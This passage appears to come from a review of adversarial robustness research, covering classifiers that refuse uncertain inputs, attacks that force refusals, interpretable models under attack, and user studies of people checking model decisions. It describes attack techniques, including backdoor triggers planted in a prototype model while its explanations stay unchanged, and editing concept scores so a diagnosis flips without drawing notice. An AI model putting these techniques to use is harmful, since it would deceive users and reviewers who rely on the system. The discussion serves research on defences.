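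When the adversarially trained network refuses inputs near the boundary, the share of unaltered images it answers correctly falls by 4.3 points and its robust accuracy at 8/255 rises by 9.1 points. When it refuses low-confidence inputs instead, the share answered correctly falls by 6.1 points and robust accuracy rises by 2.4. The robust accuracy figures come from 1,000 images, so each could be off by about three points, but that is too little to account for the 9.1-point gain.

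CCAT rejects few of the unaltered images it would classify correctly, but its robust accuracy is zero when rejections of slightly altered images count as errors. Chen and colleagues found this even when they counted only rejections of images altered by at most 0.4/255, a change too small to store in an ordinary image file because such files hold whole-number colour values.

Refusing inputs near the boundary lowers robust accuracy if every refusal counts as an error. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network has at most 44.4% robust accuracy with refusals, compared with 47.6% without them. The TRADES version has at most 45.9% with refusals and 48.7% without. The ranking of refusal methods can also change with the choice of loss. On handwritten digits with a ramp loss and t = 1, TRADES has a total loss of 0.292 with the boundary method, about three times the 0.095 it has when it refuses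 at low confidence. The boundary method does worse here because it refuses many inputs with large changes that the network could have labelled.

Chen and colleagues attacked every method with attacks adapted to it. Some tried to make the classifier accept an input and mislabel it, and others tried to make it reject the input. CCAT's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 43.7% under the attack from its original paper and 27.7% under the new one. At 16/255, it was 38.2% and 8.8%. Their own defence also did worse under attacks designed for it than under a standard set of attacks, with the TRADES version dropping from 61.5% to 57.1%. They designed those attacks themselves, and a later team might find stronger ones.

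These networks are small by current standards. The most robust CIFAR-10 model on the RobustBench leaderboard labels 75.28% of images correctly at 8/255 without refusing any, more than any rejecting classifier in the table. Chen and colleagues' comparison shows what refusal can add to a given network, but it gives little evidence of how robust the best current network would be with the same refusal rule.

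### The price of doubling the budget for 1-NN

A calculation with 1-NN shows how much is lost by refusing images, independent of the choice of network. On the 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes that Hagai and Weiss tested, 1-NN labelled 75.11% of unaltered images correctly and had a robust accuracy of 52.96% at an ℓ2 budget of 1.74. Tramèr's second construction turns 1-NN into a classifier that refuses any image within 1.74 of the decision boundary.

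The new classifier resists wrong labels at a budget of 3.48 on the same 52.96% of images. Those are also the only images it labels correctly when unaltered, because it rejects every other image that 1-NN got right. Doubling the budget therefore reduces accuracy on unaltered images by 22.15 percentage points, a loss of nearly three in ten of 1-NN's correct answers.

The same calculation applies to the other figures from that experiment. The TRADES figures under attack are upper limits, so the losses calculated from them are lower limits.

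| Classifier | Budget after conversion | Correct before (%) | Correct after (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-NN | ℓ2, 3.48 | 75.11 | 52.96 | 22.15 |
| 1-NN | ℓ∞, 16/255 | 75.11 | 58.76 | 16.35 |
| TRADES, tuned | ℓ2, 3.48 | 92.71 | 27.87 | 64.84 |
| TRADES, tuned | ℓ∞, 16/255 | 92.71 | 73.36 | 19.35 |

Classifiers that are less robust at the smaller budget have to reject more inputs. TRADES rejects three times as many as 1-NN under ℓ2 and slightly more under ℓ∞, though under ℓ∞ it still gives far more correct answers than 1-NN.

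The averages give only a range for 1-NN's coverage with rejection. It answers the 52.96% of unaltered images that it still gets right, and may also answer some or all of the 24.89% that it got wrong without rejection, since an image can lie deep inside the wrong region. Coverage on unaltered images is therefore between 52.96% and 77.85%, and selective accuracy is at least 68%. Always giving the same label would be right half the time on these two-class problems, so 1-NN gains very little for the 22 points of accuracy it loses.

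An attacker can also easily force refusals. With a budget of 3.48, an attacker can make the classifier refuse any image less than 5.22 from the boundary, and a tiny change is enough for images just over 1.74 away. A narrower refusal zone would lose fewer correct answers but also protect fewer images from wrong labels at the larger budget.

### Refusing inputs far from stored examples

Other defences reject inputs that fit the training data poorly. Neural rejection attaches a second classifier to the features from a network's last hidden layer. This classifier scores each class by the input's similarity to stored training examples, and the system rejects the input if no score reaches a threshold. Deep neural rejection attaches classifiers to several layers and combines their results.

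The number of stored examples can be large. *FADER* (Crecchi, Melis and colleagues, 2020) replaces them with a small set of learned prototypes, each with its own setting for how quickly similarity falls with distance. This cut the number of points for neural rejection from 736 to 10 on MNIST and from more than 5,000 to 100 on CIFAR-10. A person could look through ten prototypes, but would see lists of network features rather than pictures of digits.

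With every threshold set to refuse 10% of unaltered images, the reported accuracy of ordinary neural rejection is 98.4% on MNIST and 91.5% on CIFAR-10. The versions with prototypes are similar, at 98.5% and 91.1%. Refusals cannot have been counted as errors in these figures, because a classifier that refuses 10% of its inputs can be right on at most 90%. If the figures cover only accepted images, neural rejection labels about 82% of all CIFAR-10 images correctly.

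Crecchi and colleagues count an attacked image as a success if the system refuses it or labels it correctly, even if the system would have refused the original. In the invented table, this gives an accuracy of 80% at the full budget. Counting this way can also make accuracy rise under attack. If refusals of unaltered inputs count as errors, accuracy before the attack is 87%. After a change too small to affect any decision, the same 80 refusals count as successes, and accuracy rises to 95%.

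Crecchi and colleagues saw accuracy rise under small changes. They attribute this to the system refusing more images, because slightly altered images land far from the training data. That may be right, since refusal rates rose too, but the change in how responses are counted would raise accuracy even if the responses stayed the same. With larger changes, the altered images' features fell among those of another class, and the system accepted the images.

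These defences were tested against an adaptive attack that steered images away from the refusal region. All of them lost accuracy more slowly than the undefended network. The attack on deep neural rejection often got stuck because the scores in the refusal region were almost flat, so Crecchi and colleagues had to run it on a smoother substitute.

### Predicting when the network is wrong

A network's confidence is the probability it assigns to its predicted label. Pang and colleagues compare this with true confidence, the probability it assigns to the correct label. If a network assigns "cat" a probability of 0.8, its true confidence is 0.8 when the image shows a cat and at most 0.2 when it shows a dog. Whenever confidence is above one half, true confidence is above one half for correct predictions and below it for wrong ones.

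Nobody knows the correct label when the classifier is in use, so Pang and colleagues train a second output to estimate true confidence. This output is a number between 0 and 1, which is multiplied by the classifier's confidence to give the rectified confidence. The ideal multiplier is 1 when the classifier is right, and at most 0.25 in the dog example.

The method provably still works if the multiplier is slightly wrong. If the multiplier is within ξ/2 of its ideal value and the confidence is above 1/(2 − ξ), the rectified confidence is above one half for every right answer and below one half for every wrong one. The confidence must be above about 0.53 if the multiplier's error is at most 0.05 (ξ = 0.1), and above about 0.67 if the error is at most 0.25 (ξ = 0.5).

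The proof holds for any input, including an adversarial one, on which the multiplier is accurate. But an attacker can look for inputs on which it is inaccurate, and the owner can't measure the error without the true label. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that only about half of the adversarial images in one of their tests met the conditions.

The accuracy tests used the rectified confidence alone, with the threshold set to refuse at most 5% of correct answers. With the same adversarial training, selective accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images was 86.91% for rectified confidence and 86.52% for ordinary confidence. Under attack at 8/255, the figures were 58.21% and 57.30%. Such a threshold refuses more than 5% of all images because it also refuses many errors. The published accuracies imply that one adversarially trained network using ordinary confidence answered about 90% of unaltered images.

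The same paper reports a much higher figure that should be read with caution. Under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, refusal raised accuracy from 48.62% to 84.32%. But AutoAttack returns the original image whenever it fails to fool the network, so the network had mislabelled every altered image in this test. The rejector therefore mainly had to tell altered images from originals, and the attack did not target the rejector.

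Pang and colleagues also designed adaptive attacks, and their method still did better against them than the others they tried. To fool both the network and the rejector, an attacker needed an ℓ∞ change about 2.6 times as large as to fool the network alone. But they counted the rejector as fooled only if its score was above the training-set median. A threshold that refuses 5% of correct answers is much easier for an attacker to pass, so this ratio probably overstates the protection.

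Chen and colleagues retested the method with their own adaptive attacks. The method refused 12.1% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images and correctly labelled 78.6% of all unaltered images. Its robust accuracy at 8/255 was 48.8% by the second count. Rejecting inputs by the confidence of an adversarially trained network gave 50.0%, so the trained rejector had no advantage over simple confidence in that test.

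### Three questions about each input

Chang, Dost and colleagues (2023), in *BAARD*, borrow a practice from chemistry, where researchers do not trust a model's prediction for a compound unlike those it learned from. Their detector asks three questions about an input and its predicted label:

1. Is any single feature unusual for that label? The applicability test measures how many standard deviations each feature is from the average for the label and takes the largest.
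2. Are there similar training examples with that label? The reliability test takes the average distance to the nearest few.
3. Does the classifier treat similar inputs in the same way? The decidability test finds the nearest training examples of any label and compares the classifier's probability for the predicted label on the input with its probabilities on those neighbours.

Suppose a classifier gives an altered 4 a 0.95 probability of being a 3. If the altered 4's neighbours, mostly genuine 4s, have an average probability of 0.05 of being a 3, with a standard deviation of 0.03, the altered 4 is 30 standard deviations above their average. A final formula combines the three scores into one.

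The method works with decision trees and support vector machines as well as neural networks, and an auditor can understand each question. For images, though, Chang and colleagues apply the tests to features inside the network, so the auditor can't check the distances by looking at the pictures. They also fit the final formula on adversarial examples, so the detector depends partly on known attacks even though its three scores come from ordinary training data.

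One of their measures is the share of attacks caught when the detector refuses 5% of legitimate inputs. Before testing, they removed the images that the classifier got wrong, so every legitimate input refused is a lost correct answer. The measure therefore does not show how many ordinary errors the detector would have prevented. They also designed a white-box attack on their own detector and report that it was difficult for the attack to pass all three tests.

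A University of Auckland project page on this line of research describes a trade-off between rejecting unforeseen attacks and keeping accuracy on clean data. It lists the difficulty of keeping that accuracy as one reason few defences are in use.

### Refusal by error-correcting code

Error-correcting codes let a designer calculate in advance part of the accuracy and coverage lost to rejection. The designer gives each class a string of bits and trains a separate yes-or-no classifier for each bit. To label an input, the system compares the string of classifier outputs with each class's string.

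Ten classes can each be assigned a ten-bit string so that any two strings differ in at least five places. A system that picks the nearest string can correct up to two wrong bits, while one that rejects anything except an exact match can detect up to four, the same factor of two as in Tramèr's theorems.

The loss of coverage can be large. If each bit is right for 98% of unaltered inputs and the errors are independent, all ten bits are right for only 82% of inputs. The system that corrects two errors would label 99.9% of inputs correctly, so requiring an exact match would reduce the share labelled correctly by about 18 points. In practice, errors are unlikely to be independent. The guarantee is also defined by the number of flipped bits, not the size of the change to the input, and one small change can flip five bits at once if the bit classifiers share features.

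### Attackers who want a refusal

An attacker who wants to cause delay may not need a wrong label. Chen and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose classifier rejects an altered speed-limit sign, so the car has to hand control to a person. A defence against wrong labels can make this attack easier, as with the six-vote rule.

Their experiment on handwritten digits is an extreme case. At a budget of 0.3, TRADES alone labelled 89.3% of digits correctly under every attack they tried. When the classifier also refused inputs near the boundary, robust accuracy was 95.8% by the second count, because an attacker could get a wrong label accepted on very few digits. But the same attacker could force a refusal on at least 95.4% of digits. These refusals took fairly large changes. When refusals counted as errors only for changes up to 0.06, robust accuracy was still 95.7%.

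The gap was smaller on CIFAR-10. There, the attacker could make the TRADES version reject but not mislabel at least 11% of images.

Forced refusals also affect other users. Suppose a lender's staff can review 12,000 applications a month that the classifier refuses to label, and normally receive 10,000. Someone who submits 5,000 more applications designed to be refused leaves 3,000 cases unreviewed that month. The lender can let applicants wait, hurry the staff or lower the threshold so that the classifier answers more often. Lowering the threshold makes wrong labels easier to get, which may have been the attacker's aim.

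### People who handle refused cases

Even at an ordinary refusal rate, most of the cases that reach a reviewer will probably be genuine. Suppose a system receives 100,000 inputs, of which 100 are adversarial, and refuses 90% of the adversarial inputs and 10% of the others. The reviewers receive 90 attacks and 9,990 genuine inputs, so one refused case in 112 is an attack. At three minutes per case, reviewing them takes 504 hours, and the system still accepts the other ten attacks.

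If the system refused only 1% of genuine inputs and still caught 90 attacks, about one in 12 refusals would be an attack. False refusals would outnumber caught attacks because there are 999 genuine inputs for every adversarial one. In either case, it would be a mistake to treat each refusal as a sign of attack.

Refusals can still be worth reviewing, because many of them prevent ordinary errors. In Chen and colleagues' experiment on CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network with refusals near the boundary refused 9.6% of unaltered images. It would have mislabelled more than half of these (5.3% of all unaltered images) and labelled the rest (4.3%) correctly. The network and reviewers together would make fewer errors than the network alone if the reviewers labelled more than 45% of the refused images correctly. If they got 95% right, overall accuracy on unaltered images would rise from 84.8%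 to 89.6%.

That target is easy to meet for photographs, and it should stay easy under attack, because a slightly altered photo of a dog still looks like a dog to a person. It may be much harder to meet for loan applications. If the form gives a false income, the reviewer sees the same false figure the classifier used, and needs other evidence, such as a payslip, to correct the decision.

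## Interpretable and black-box models under the same attacks

Researchers can test whether an interpretable design makes a model robust by attacking interpretable and black-box models in the same way. Hoedt and colleagues did this in 2025 with models that rate the emotions in film music. The interpretable model withstood the attack much better than two black-box models and about as well as two adversarially trained models. But it had also been trained on data that was not used to train the others.

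### Emotions in film music

The readable model was a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts named concepts and then calculates its answer from those concepts alone. A neural network turns ten seconds of music into scores for seven qualities, such as melodiousness, dissonance and rhythmic complexity. The model then calculates each of eight emotion ratings as a weighted sum of those scores. If dissonance has a weight of 0.6 for tension, raising the dissonance score by 1 raises the tension rating by 0.6. A person can follow the weighted sum, but not how the network arrived at the dissonance score.

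Hoedt and colleagues compared the concept model with two black-box models. One predicts the emotions directly. The other has the same seven-number layer, but its numbers weren't trained to match named qualities. They also made an adversarially trained version of each black box.

The attack repeatedly changed the input in the direction that increased the model's error, for up to 1,000 steps, without changing any input value by more than 0.001. The table gives each model's average correlation with the experts' ratings on unaltered music, where 1 is perfect agreement. The last column describes the increase in error in words because Hoedt and colleagues plot it without listing the values.

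| Model | Correlation on unaltered music | Increase in error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Black box, direct | 0.73 | large |
| Black box, seven-number layer | 0.70 | large |
| Concept bottleneck | 0.67 | small |
| Direct, adversarially trained | 0.67 | small |
| Seven-number layer, adversarially trained | 0.66 | small |

The concept model's robustness therefore came with a correlation 0.03 to 0.06 lower than the black boxes', about the same loss as adversarial training caused. The five models had almost the same average error on unaltered music. Under attack, the concept model's advantage was clear for tension and tenderness, but the models' predictions looked more alike for anger and energy.

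The difference between the concept model and each black box was statistically significant (t = 13.04 and 12.10, each with 359 degrees of freedom). Those degrees of freedom imply 360 pairs of errors, which matches 36 test excerpts in each of ten training runs. The same excerpts recur in every run, so the pairs are not independent and the test overstates the certainty. Hoedt and colleagues did not test the difference between the concept model and the adversarially trained models.

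The narrow layer is unlikely to have caused the robustness, since the second black box had it too and was still fragile. The extra training data are harder to rule out as a cause. All five models learned from 360 film-music excerpts, but the concept model also learned from 5,000 clips that musicians had rated for the seven qualities. More varied training music might have made any model more robust. A fairer control would train a black box on the same 5,000 clips, with labels that do not correspond to anything a listener could name.

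The adversarial training used for comparison was also mild, because the models saw altered music only in every fifth pass through the data. The attack was crude because each step was 0.002, twice the permitted change, so nearly all the input values were at one limit or the other after every step. A search with smaller steps, or one that does not rely on gradients, might have found more damaging inputs for some of the models. Hoedt and colleagues note that they tested only one interpretable model on one task.

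### Attacks on the concept layer

*When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (Sridhar, 2026) argues that named concepts give attackers a new target. In a model that diagnoses skin lesions, for example, an attacker might lower the score for "irregular border" so that a malignant lesion gets a benign label. The explanation would then agree with the wrong diagnosis, so a reviewer who read only the explanation would find nothing odd.

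In Sridhar's experiment, a network scores 312 attributes of a bird from 0 to 1, and a weighted sum of those scores picks one of 15 species. The attack changes the attribute scores directly. The boundary between two species is flat, so the smallest change that crosses it is m/‖w₁ − w₂‖, where m is the correct species' score minus the other's, and w₁ and w₂ are the two species' weights. If m is 2 and ‖w₁ − w₂‖ is 4, for example, a change of 0.5 is enough. Sridhar reports an average smallest change of 0.46 for the ordinary model, which is less than moving one attribute halfway from absent to present.

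The proposed defence, SPECTRA, adds a term to the training objective that rewards increasing the smallest input change needed to fool the classifier. The table shows the reported results for several strengths of this term.

| Strength | Accuracy (%) | Reported average smallest change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.2 | 0.46 |
| 0.079 | 70.7 | 1.97 |
| 0.083 (recommended) | 70.2 | 14.30 |
| 0.100 | 61.6 | 4,249.58 |
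| 1.000 | 46.0 | 36,764,692 |

At the strength that raises the smallest change from 0.46 to 4,249.58, accuracy is 10.6 percentage points lower. The paper's abstract reports the rise to over 4,200 together with accuracy that stays within 2.2% of the baseline, but those two figures come from different settings.

The large distances also cannot be right for most correctly labelled birds. Each of the 312 scores runs from 0 to 1, so two sets of scores can be at most √312, or about 17.7, apart. The midpoint between two correctly labelled birds of different species is therefore less than 8.9 from each. If both birds kept their labels under every change up to 8.9, the midpoint would have two labels, which is impossible. So even the recommended setting's 14.30 is too large to be a typical distance.

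One possible cause is that the training term rewards distance from the boundary regardless of which side the bird is on. A model can then improve its score by being badly wrong about some species, and a model that gave every bird the same label would score best.

Sridhar also claims that a defence in concept space protects against pixel changes. As with the feature guarantee of Khan and colleagues, this requires a limit on how much the network can amplify a change, and Sridhar gives no value for that limit. A stronger theorem in the paper, that larger concept changes always need larger pixel changes, is false. If a network multiplies pixel changes by 1 in one direction and by 10 in another, a concept change of 1 in the first direction needs a pixel change of 1, while a concept change of 2 in the second needs only 0.2.

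The direct evidence about pixels consists of two albatross photographs. The defended model kept its label on both, while the ordinary model changed its label, but two photographs are too few to estimate robust accuracy.

### Who can change a concept

In most systems, an attacker who could overwrite the concept scores could probably overwrite the label as well, because both are on the owner's computer. An outsider has to alter the picture, and can aim the change directly at the wrong label without knowing what the concepts are called. The concept layer does not give them an extra way in. Before Sridhar, Sinha and colleagues had examined how altered inputs affect concept bottleneck models, in 2023 work cited by Baniecki and Biecek.

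One attraction of these models is that people can supply or correct the concept scores, and the attack is more realistic where they do. A dermatologist who disagrees with a score of 0.8 for "irregular border" can change it to 0.1, and the model recalculates the diagnosis. Someone with permission to make such corrections, but not to change diagnoses, could still get the diagnosis they wanted by editing a few scores. In the log, the edits would look like ordinary clinical judgement. The smallest change in concept space that reverses a decision is useful to an auditor here, because it measures how little editing the attack would need.

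Named concepts also let an auditor check a model's scores against the picture. If the score for "irregular border" is low but the picture shows a ragged one, a person can see the disagreement. Baniecki and Biecek therefore expect hidden manipulation to be easier to find in concept models, though they did not test this. The check catches an attack only if someone makes the comparison and the altered concepts are visibly false.

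### Birds, cars and hidden triggers

A learned prototype has no name to check, so the user gets a picture instead. The car experiment shows that this picture may reveal little about the decision. During normal training, the model replaces each prototype with the features of the closest patch in a training photograph, so that the prototype can be shown as a picture. Baniecki and Biecek instead took the closest patches from photographs of cars, then retrained the final layer, which weighs the similarities. The table gives the accuracy on birds of three versions of the model, each with a different underlying network.

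| Underlying network | Bird prototypes (%) | Car prototypes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5 | 77.8 |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1 | 83.6 |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2 | 85.7 |

For one small seabird, the strongest evidence for the correct species was the similarity of its eye to a car's headlight, which scored 3.23 out of a possible 4.

The prototypes probably work like landmarks. If the network already separates the bird species, a bird's similarities to 2,000 car patches can locate it in the network's feature space, much as distances to three lighthouses fix a ship's position. The bird doesn't have to look like a car for this to work. The explanation is accurate in that the model did use those similarities, but it doesn't give a person a reason to believe the label.

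The tampering altered the model, not its inputs, but Deep k-Nearest Neighbors has the same weakness because it also compares learned features. With the certified prototypes that use pixel distance, an auditor can at least recompute the distance from the two pictures.

Baniecki and Biecek also planted backdoors, or hidden rules for changing the label, in PIP-Net, another prototype model. They retrained the model to swap its label whenever a small patch (the trigger) appeared in a corner of the picture, while keeping the displayed explanation close to the original. On pictures of skin lesions, the accuracy of the model with the strongest network fell only from 87.6% to 87.5%, and the patch changed 91.0% of its predictions. In a second version of the attack, the model highlighted other parts of the picture as evidence for the wrong label, and the patch changed 97.3% of predictions.

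Inspecting every prototype might not expose the backdoor, because the pictures used to display the prototypes contain no triggers. The experiment did not include an ordinary network for comparison, so it does not show whether prototype models are easier to corrupt than black-box models.

PIP-Net's ability to abstain also failed in these tests. It is meant to abstain when an input matches none of its prototypes. But when Baniecki and Biecek gave the medical models photographs of birds, the models treated about 65% of them as familiar and never abstained.

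### A white-box network for handwritten digits

The most favourable result comes from a very small task. Satkiewicz (2024), in *Towards White Box Deep Learning*, built a network to tell handwritten 3s from 5s. It has about 5,000 adjustable numbers and four layers, each with a job that a person can describe:

1. Sort each pixel into off, on or undecided.
2. Check whether the pixel lies on a bright line.
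3. Compare the image with eight learned shapes, each in 32 slightly shifted, rotated or stretched versions.
4. Choose "3" if one of the four shapes for a 3 matches and those for a 5 do not, and the reverse for "5".

The network was trained without adversarial examples. It labels about 99.5% of unaltered digits correctly, and about 92% under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. Satkiewicz also measured about 89% accuracy under an ℓ2 attack with a budget of 1.5.

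The first layer explains much of this. It treats values below 0.365 as off and values above 0.556 as on. A black pixel raised from 0 to 0.3 stays off, and a white pixel lowered from 1 to 0.7 stays on. Handwritten digits are mostly black and white, so the layer cancels most of the changes an attacker can make. But the same change of 0.3 can turn a grey pixel at 0.5 off or on, by moving it to 0.2 or 0.8. Photographs contain many intermediate values, so the method is hard to apply to them.

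Satkiewicz removed parts of the network to see what each contributed. Adding the first layer raised accuracy under attack from 0% to about 86%, and the second added about six points. Random noise in the training images added about 62 points. The shapes in the third layer are the easiest part for a person to understand, but they are easy to fool when applied directly to the image. Satkiewicz concludes that a model can be interpretable without being robust.

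Readability did help with diagnosis. Satkiewicz looked at which shapes matched the attacked images, saw that large changes in brightness were causing the errors, and designed the first two layers to remove those changes. A developer would find it much harder to diagnose an ordinary network this way.

The network can also pass uncertain digits to a person. Satkiewicz reports that it can be 98% accurate on the attacked digits it answers while keeping 80% of its correct answers. By these figures, it would refuse about a quarter of attacked digits. The attack aimed to cause wrong labels but not high confidence, so a stronger attacker might get more wrong answers accepted.

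The same paper extends the design to all ten digits, using 50 shapes and about 20,000 adjustable numbers. This version correctly labels about 98% of unaltered digits and 80% of attacked ones. The 80% is an upper limit because stronger attacks could lower it, whereas certified prototypes have a proven minimum of 78.68% for attacks within the same size limit. Satkiewicz describes early results on CIFAR-10 photographs as promising but says the layers would need careful redesign.

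### Which way the influence runs

The evidence supports the claim that robust training makes image models easier to interpret. People often merge this with the claim that an interpretable design makes a model robust, but only a few cases favour that second claim, and most of them have another plausible explanation.

There is good reason to expect the first claim to hold. If tiny changes to an input can alter the label a network assigns, the nearest counterfactuals will look like the original with some noise added, whereas if only large changes can alter it, the counterfactuals are more likely to contain something a person can see, such as the strokes that turn a 3 into an 8.

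*Are Neural Networks Robust to Gradient-Based Adversaries Also More Explainable?* (Appachi Senthilkumar, 2024), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tested its title question on handwritten digits and a table of Californian housing data. It measured a counterfactual's implausibility as its average distance from the 100 nearest real examples of the new class. Some searches for counterfactuals stopped as soon as the label changed, while others continued until the input was close to what the network had learned as typical of the new class.

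The table compares ordinary training with the strongest of three levels of adversarial training. Lower implausibility is better, but it is measured with a different distance on each data set, so scores cannot be compared between the two.

| Data and training | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) | Implausibility at the boundary | Implausibility of typical examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
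| Digits, ordinary | 98.1 | 0.2 | 0.437 | 0.390 |
| Digits, adversarial | 96.9 | 65.3 | 0.412 | 0.221 |
| Housing, ordinary | 85.7 | 21.7 | 1.673 | 2.358 |
| Housing, adversarial | 77.1 | 64.7 | 1.196 | 2.762 |

For digits, adversarial training improved counterfactuals at the decision boundary and, even more, those typical of a class. For housing, it improved the boundary counterfactuals but made the typical ones worse, and clean accuracy fell by 8.6 points. Appachi Senthilkumar suggests that adversarial training moved the network's representation of a typical house away from real houses.

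The networks were small, with one hidden layer each, and no people judged the explanations. A counterfactual can resemble real examples without helping anyone understand the decision.

*An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness* (Noack, Ahern and colleagues, 2019) tested whether making a network more interpretable also makes it more robust. A network's gradients show how strongly each pixel affects its output. In adversarially trained networks, they often pick out the parts of an image that a person would consider important. Noack and colleagues took gradient maps from such a network and trained a new network to produce small gradients that pointed in similar directions. The new network was more robust than one trained in the ordinary way, and smoothing the maps first made it more robust still.

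This only partly supports the second claim, because the target maps came from a network that was already robust. The new network may have inherited robustness along with readable gradients. Noack and colleagues argue that copying does not explain the whole effect, because smoothing brought an extra benefit. Smaller gradients also protect a network whether or not anyone can interpret them, since halving a gradient roughly doubles the input change needed for the same effect. Noack and colleagues present the method as a way to study the connection and do not recommend it as a practical defence.

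Their networks were also black boxes, though their gradients were more readable. A result about such networks does not carry over to decision trees or nearest neighbours, which are readable because of how they calculate the label.

Another argument for the second claim is that interpretable models tend to be simpler, and that a simpler model leaves an attacker less to exploit. In *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025) give a reason to doubt that simpler models are less exploitable. They study networks that are easy to compress because a few neurons or directions account for most of the computation.

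Suppose a layer can stretch its input along 100 independent directions, and the squares of the 100 stretches add up to 100. If the stretches are equal, each is 1. If one direction accounts for the whole total, its stretch is 10, and an attacker who finds it gets ten times the effect that a change of the same size would have with equal stretches.

Barsbey and colleagues prove an upper limit on a network's sensitivity that rises as its weights become more concentrated in this way. In a small test network, the correlation between this limit and the measured loss under attack was 0.947. More compressible networks were more fragile across several designs and image datasets, including after adversarial training. Most of these comparisons used networks before any compression, so the fragility came from the concentrated weights and not from deleting parts of the network.

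Concentrated weights also made the networks more vulnerable to universal adversarial examples, in which one fixed change works on many inputs. Increasing the overall size of the weights made networks easier to attack one input at a time, but did not make them more vulnerable to universal adversarial examples.

Earlier studies disagree about how compression affects robustness, and some find that moderate compression improves it. A compressed network may also still have millions of weights, so the result concerns models with fewer working parts and does not directly show how robust a short, readable rule would be.

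## Studies of people checking decisions, and of classifiers in use

A readable rule helps catch an attack only if the person reading it notices that something is wrong. Researchers have tested people on this much less often than they have attacked models. Of the three main user studies discussed here, one showed people adversarial images, and the other two tested whether people notice a model's ordinary mistakes.

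### Seeing the formula and missing the error

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 online participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a simple formula. Some participants saw the formula's weights and others saw only its predictions. The predictions were the same for everyone, so any difference in behaviour came from the display.

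People who saw a formula with two features were better at predicting its output. But the formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it badly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. In three of the four experiments, people who could see that weight corrected the price less than people who could not. The table gives the difference in standard deviations, calculated from the published test statistics. On the usual scale, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

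| Experiment | Participants | Conditions | Reduction in correction when people saw the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | 0.19 |
| 2 | 750 | Prices a tenth as high | 0.34 |
| 3 | 1,000 | People made their own estimates before seeing the model | no significant difference |
| 4, without a warning | 397 | No guess at the model's output | 0.37 |
| 4, with a warning | 403 | Message that the apartment was unusual | no significant difference |

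Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the weights distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. They also considered anchoring, because participants in the first two experiments had to guess the formula's output before giving their own price. Those who knew the weights guessed high and may have kept their own price close to that guess. The effect remained in the fourth experiment, which left out the guess, so anchoring cannot be the whole explanation.

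The warning is a simple remedy, but the experimenters already knew which apartments were unusual. A working system would have to detect unusual cases itself, perhaps with a distance limit like those used for rejection. An adversarial example might not trigger the warning, since the attacker can look for inputs that seem normal.

The experimenters had seen from the formula that extra bathrooms would inflate the price, and they designed the apartments accordingly. Readability therefore helped people looking for a flaw in the model, but not people working through one case after another. Attackers and auditors are in the first group, while staff who check daily decisions are more like the second.

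The participants were laypeople who estimated apartment prices instead of checking labels. The apartments were not adversarial examples, because nobody had altered a real case and hidden the change.

### Prototypes that convince people of wrong labels

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies with 50 participants each. In one task, people saw a photograph of a bird and an explanation of the model's label, and judged whether the label was right. The species names were hidden, so people had to rely on the explanation.

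ProtoPNet explains a label by matching parts of the photograph with stored picture patches. ProtoTree arranges such patches in a decision tree and checks for one at each step. The other two methods show heatmaps, which colour the parts of the picture that mattered most.

| Explanation | Right labels that people believed (%) | Wrong labels that people believed (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
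| ProtoPNet, prototypes | 73.2 | 53.6 | 19.6 |
| ProtoTree, prototypes in a tree | 66.0 | 62.8 | 3.2 |
| BagNet, heatmap | 75.6 | 57.6 | 18.0 |
| GradCAM, heatmap | 72.4 | 67.2 | 5.2 |

Guessing would give a difference of about zero, and people using ProtoTree did little better. When people had to choose the right label from four explained options, they succeeded 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree, compared with 25% for guessing. These figures cover only pictures that the model had labelled correctly.

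Participants answered 86.5% of questions about a simple decision tree correctly, but they had trouble judging whether a bird resembled a patch. Their similarity ratings had a correlation of only 0.06 with ProtoTree's scores. This is consistent with the experiment in which car prototypes were used to identify birds. The real trees also have up to ten questions, which overwhelmed people in pilot tests, so Kim and colleagues showed participants the model's earlier answers and asked them to judge only the last two steps.

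*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that this design hides the similarity scores and sorts the prototypes by class, which is not how many of these models decide. A more faithful display might have helped people more. Although the explanations had done little to help participants find errors, participants still valued them. On average, they would switch to a model without explanations only if it was 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk ones.

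### Neighbours shown to people under attack

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 laypeople whether a neural network had labelled pictures correctly. Everyone saw the picture, the label and the network's confidence. Some also saw a heatmap, and others saw the three most similar training pictures from the predicted class (nearest neighbours). A third of the test pictures were adversarial, with changes of up to 16/255, and the researchers did not tell participants this. They allowed such large changes because saving the pictures as ordinary JPEG files undid most weaker attacks.

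The table gives the percentage of correct judgements, which for wrong and adversarial pictures is the percentage of labels that people rejected. The adversarial columns are calculated from the published averages, and the calculation reproduces the one figure that Nguyen and colleagues report for neighbours, 75.07% on ImageNet.

| Shown with the label | ImageNet, label right | ImageNet, ordinary error | ImageNet, adversarial | Dogs, label right | Dogs, ordinary error | Dogs, adversarial |
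|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 85.6 | 60.8 | 71 | 75.1 | 41.7 | 68 |
| Confidence and GradCAM heatmap | 89.1 | 59.4 | 70 | 77.9 | 39.5 | 65 |
| Confidence and three neighbours | 89.3 | 63.3 | 75 | 79.6 | 33.0 | 58 |

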